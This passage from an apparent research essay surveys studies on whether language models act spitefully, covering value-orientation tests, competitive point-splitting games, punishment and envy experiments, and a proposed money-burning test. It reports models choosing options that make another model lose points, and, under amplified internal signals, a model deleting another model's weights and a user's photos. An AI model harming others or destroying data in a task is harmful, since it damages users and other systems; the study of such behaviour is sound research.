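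Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026), in *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, gave this test to eight language models, including GPT-5.4 and two versions of Qwen 3.5. Their average scores were all between 8° and 37°, within the range spanned by the most common human scores, and none was in the competitive range.

The official categories are too broad to detect mild spite. A consistent player with the spiteful utility would score −7.8°, which counts as individualistic, at any λ between 0 and 3/7. The score would fall to −16.3° only at higher values of λ. But every model averaged at least 8°, so these results show no sign of even mild spite.

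However, the scores changed when the researchers reversed the order of the options. GPT-5.4's score also moved from self-interested to prosocial when they asked it to predict a participant's choice instead of making its own. Saponara and colleagues conclude that the scores don't reflect stable, human-like preferences. They also found no link between a model's score and how it played a separate cooperation game.

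Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, found a similar gap between tests and games in three open-weight models. The models gave their partner's payoff about as much weight as their own in choice tasks designed to reveal preferences, but almost none in three games about contributions and shared resources.

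The second result could hide spite, because the researchers didn't allow the weight on the partner's payoff to be negative. A mildly spiteful model and a purely selfish one could both get an estimate near zero. The researchers did allow for a preference for or against a gap between the two payoffs, and found little of either. This is some evidence against a preference for being ahead, but the measure doesn't distinguish being ahead from being behind.

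Other findings count against general spite. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) reports that agents take other agents' payoffs into account when they have the option to cooperate, and models this as a positive weight on those payoffs. In *The Pain Axis* (2026), Qwen 2.5 never chose to delete another model's weights or a user's photos when doing nothing was an option.

In the same experiment, this restraint weakened when the researchers strengthened an internal signal they associate with pain. The model then deleted the other model's weights 58% of the time and the photos 75% of the time. But it also deleted its own weights 75% of the time, up from 5%, which looks more like general destructiveness than a wish to harm others.

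### Competition, revenge and envy

Models are more willing to harm others when a prompt makes the situation competitive. Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues (2025), in *neuralFOMO*, asked eight models to choose how many points they and another model would get. In one version, the options were:

| Option | Own points | Other model's points | Spite weights at which it is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 7 | below 0.17 |
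| B | 4 | 1 | 0.17 to 0.67 |
| C | 2 | −2 | 0.67 to 0.75 |
| D | −1 | −6 | above 0.75 |

The last column follows from the spiteful utility. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 kept choosing B, giving up 1 point to make the other model lose 6. Llama 4 Maverick switched to options that made the other model lose heavily, even when it lost points itself. Mistral Small kept choosing what it considered fair.

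We can't treat these ranges as measurements of the models' spite. The prompt presented the task as an evaluation out of 100 points and told each model whether it was ahead or behind. In a similar version of the task, Claude explained that a modest lead was reasonable in a competitive evaluation. A model that didn't want to harm anyone but thought its job was to finish ahead could make the same choices.

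When Abels and colleagues told models to care only about widening the payoff gap, the estimated weight on inequality was −0.99 on a scale from −1 to 1. Without such instructions, the same models had weights near zero. An operator who tells an agent to beat its rivals may therefore get spiteful behaviour from a model that shows none by default.

Models may also make harmful choices because they were provoked. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025), models can give up 6 points to remove 30 from a partner who gave them nothing. An unprovoked model would do this only if its spite weight were above 0.2, but a provoked model may just be enforcing a norm.

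*Outraged AI* (2025) lets models spend up to 9 of their 10 points to wipe out the earnings of someone who divided money unfairly, and concludes that emotion influences their punishments more than cost does. This result could indicate vengefulness, which Macé and colleagues count as spite if the agent values the harm for its own sake. The result provides little evidence about how a model would treat someone who had done nothing wrong.

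Studies of envy come closest to giving a spite weight. In a common model, a player who is behind loses α points of utility for every point of the gap. *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (2026) rewrites this as a weight of 1 + α on the player's own payoff and −α on the other's, which is equivalent to a spite weight of α/(1 + α) that applies only while the player is behind.

*Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) estimates α for language models with the ultimatum game, in which one player offers a share of some money and both get nothing if the other refuses. The estimate is based on the lowest offer that a model accepts more than half the time. Because offers are whole numbers and the stakes range from only 2 to 10 units, the estimate can be very rough. A player who accepts 1 unit out of 4 could have any α up to 0.5, which corresponds to a spite weight of up to a third.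 Accepting 1 unit out of 10 implies an α of at most 0.125.

### How to measure a spite weight

None of these studies gives a reliable spite weight for a language model. Without a competitive prompt, most of the evidence suggests weights at or below zero, where a negative weight means goodwill. But the results depend on the task and its wording, and some of the methods couldn't have detected mild spite.

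Economists use the money-burning game to test for spite in people. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026), participants could spend up to 40 tokens of their own money to reduce other people's bonuses, with no gain to themselves. A version for language models could let the model choose between 100 points for each side and giving up c of its own points to reduce the other side's payoff by 40. A model with λ = 0.25 would choose the second option whenever c was below 10. Varying c would show the point at which a model switches from one option to the other.

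The choices should be private and one-off, with no ranking, no mention of competition and no earlier wrongdoing by the other side. Some should let the model give up part of its own payoff to help the other side, so that the estimate of spite can be negative. Repeating the experiment with an instruction to finish ahead would show how much spite the instruction adds, and repeating it with a provocation would show how much a desire for revenge adds.

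In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) develop a method for studying attitudes to risk that would also suit this experiment. For open-weight models, they read the internal scores that determine how likely a model is to choose each option, which reveals the strength of a preference as well as its direction. Across twelve models, the order of preferences was fairly stable, but their strength changed with the position of the options and the presence of irrelevant alternatives. A test for spite would therefore need to vary the order and wording many times, especially near the point where the model switches its choice.

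Buchanan and Foster also trained a model to have a chosen attitude to risk, and its choices closely matched the target. If the same technique works for spite, researchers could create agents with known values of λ and let them play one-shot program games, with and without access to each other's code. In matching pennies, access should make no difference on average to agents that randomise privately. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it should make cooperation possible at any λ below 1.

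Imperfect reading should lower that limit. If 12% of the opponents that an agent identified as cooperators were really defectors, then by the earlier formula, cooperating with them would stop being worthwhile at a λ of about 0.73. Agents that still cooperated at a λ well above 0.73 would either be reading each other more accurately than assumed or be less spiteful than their training was supposed to make them.
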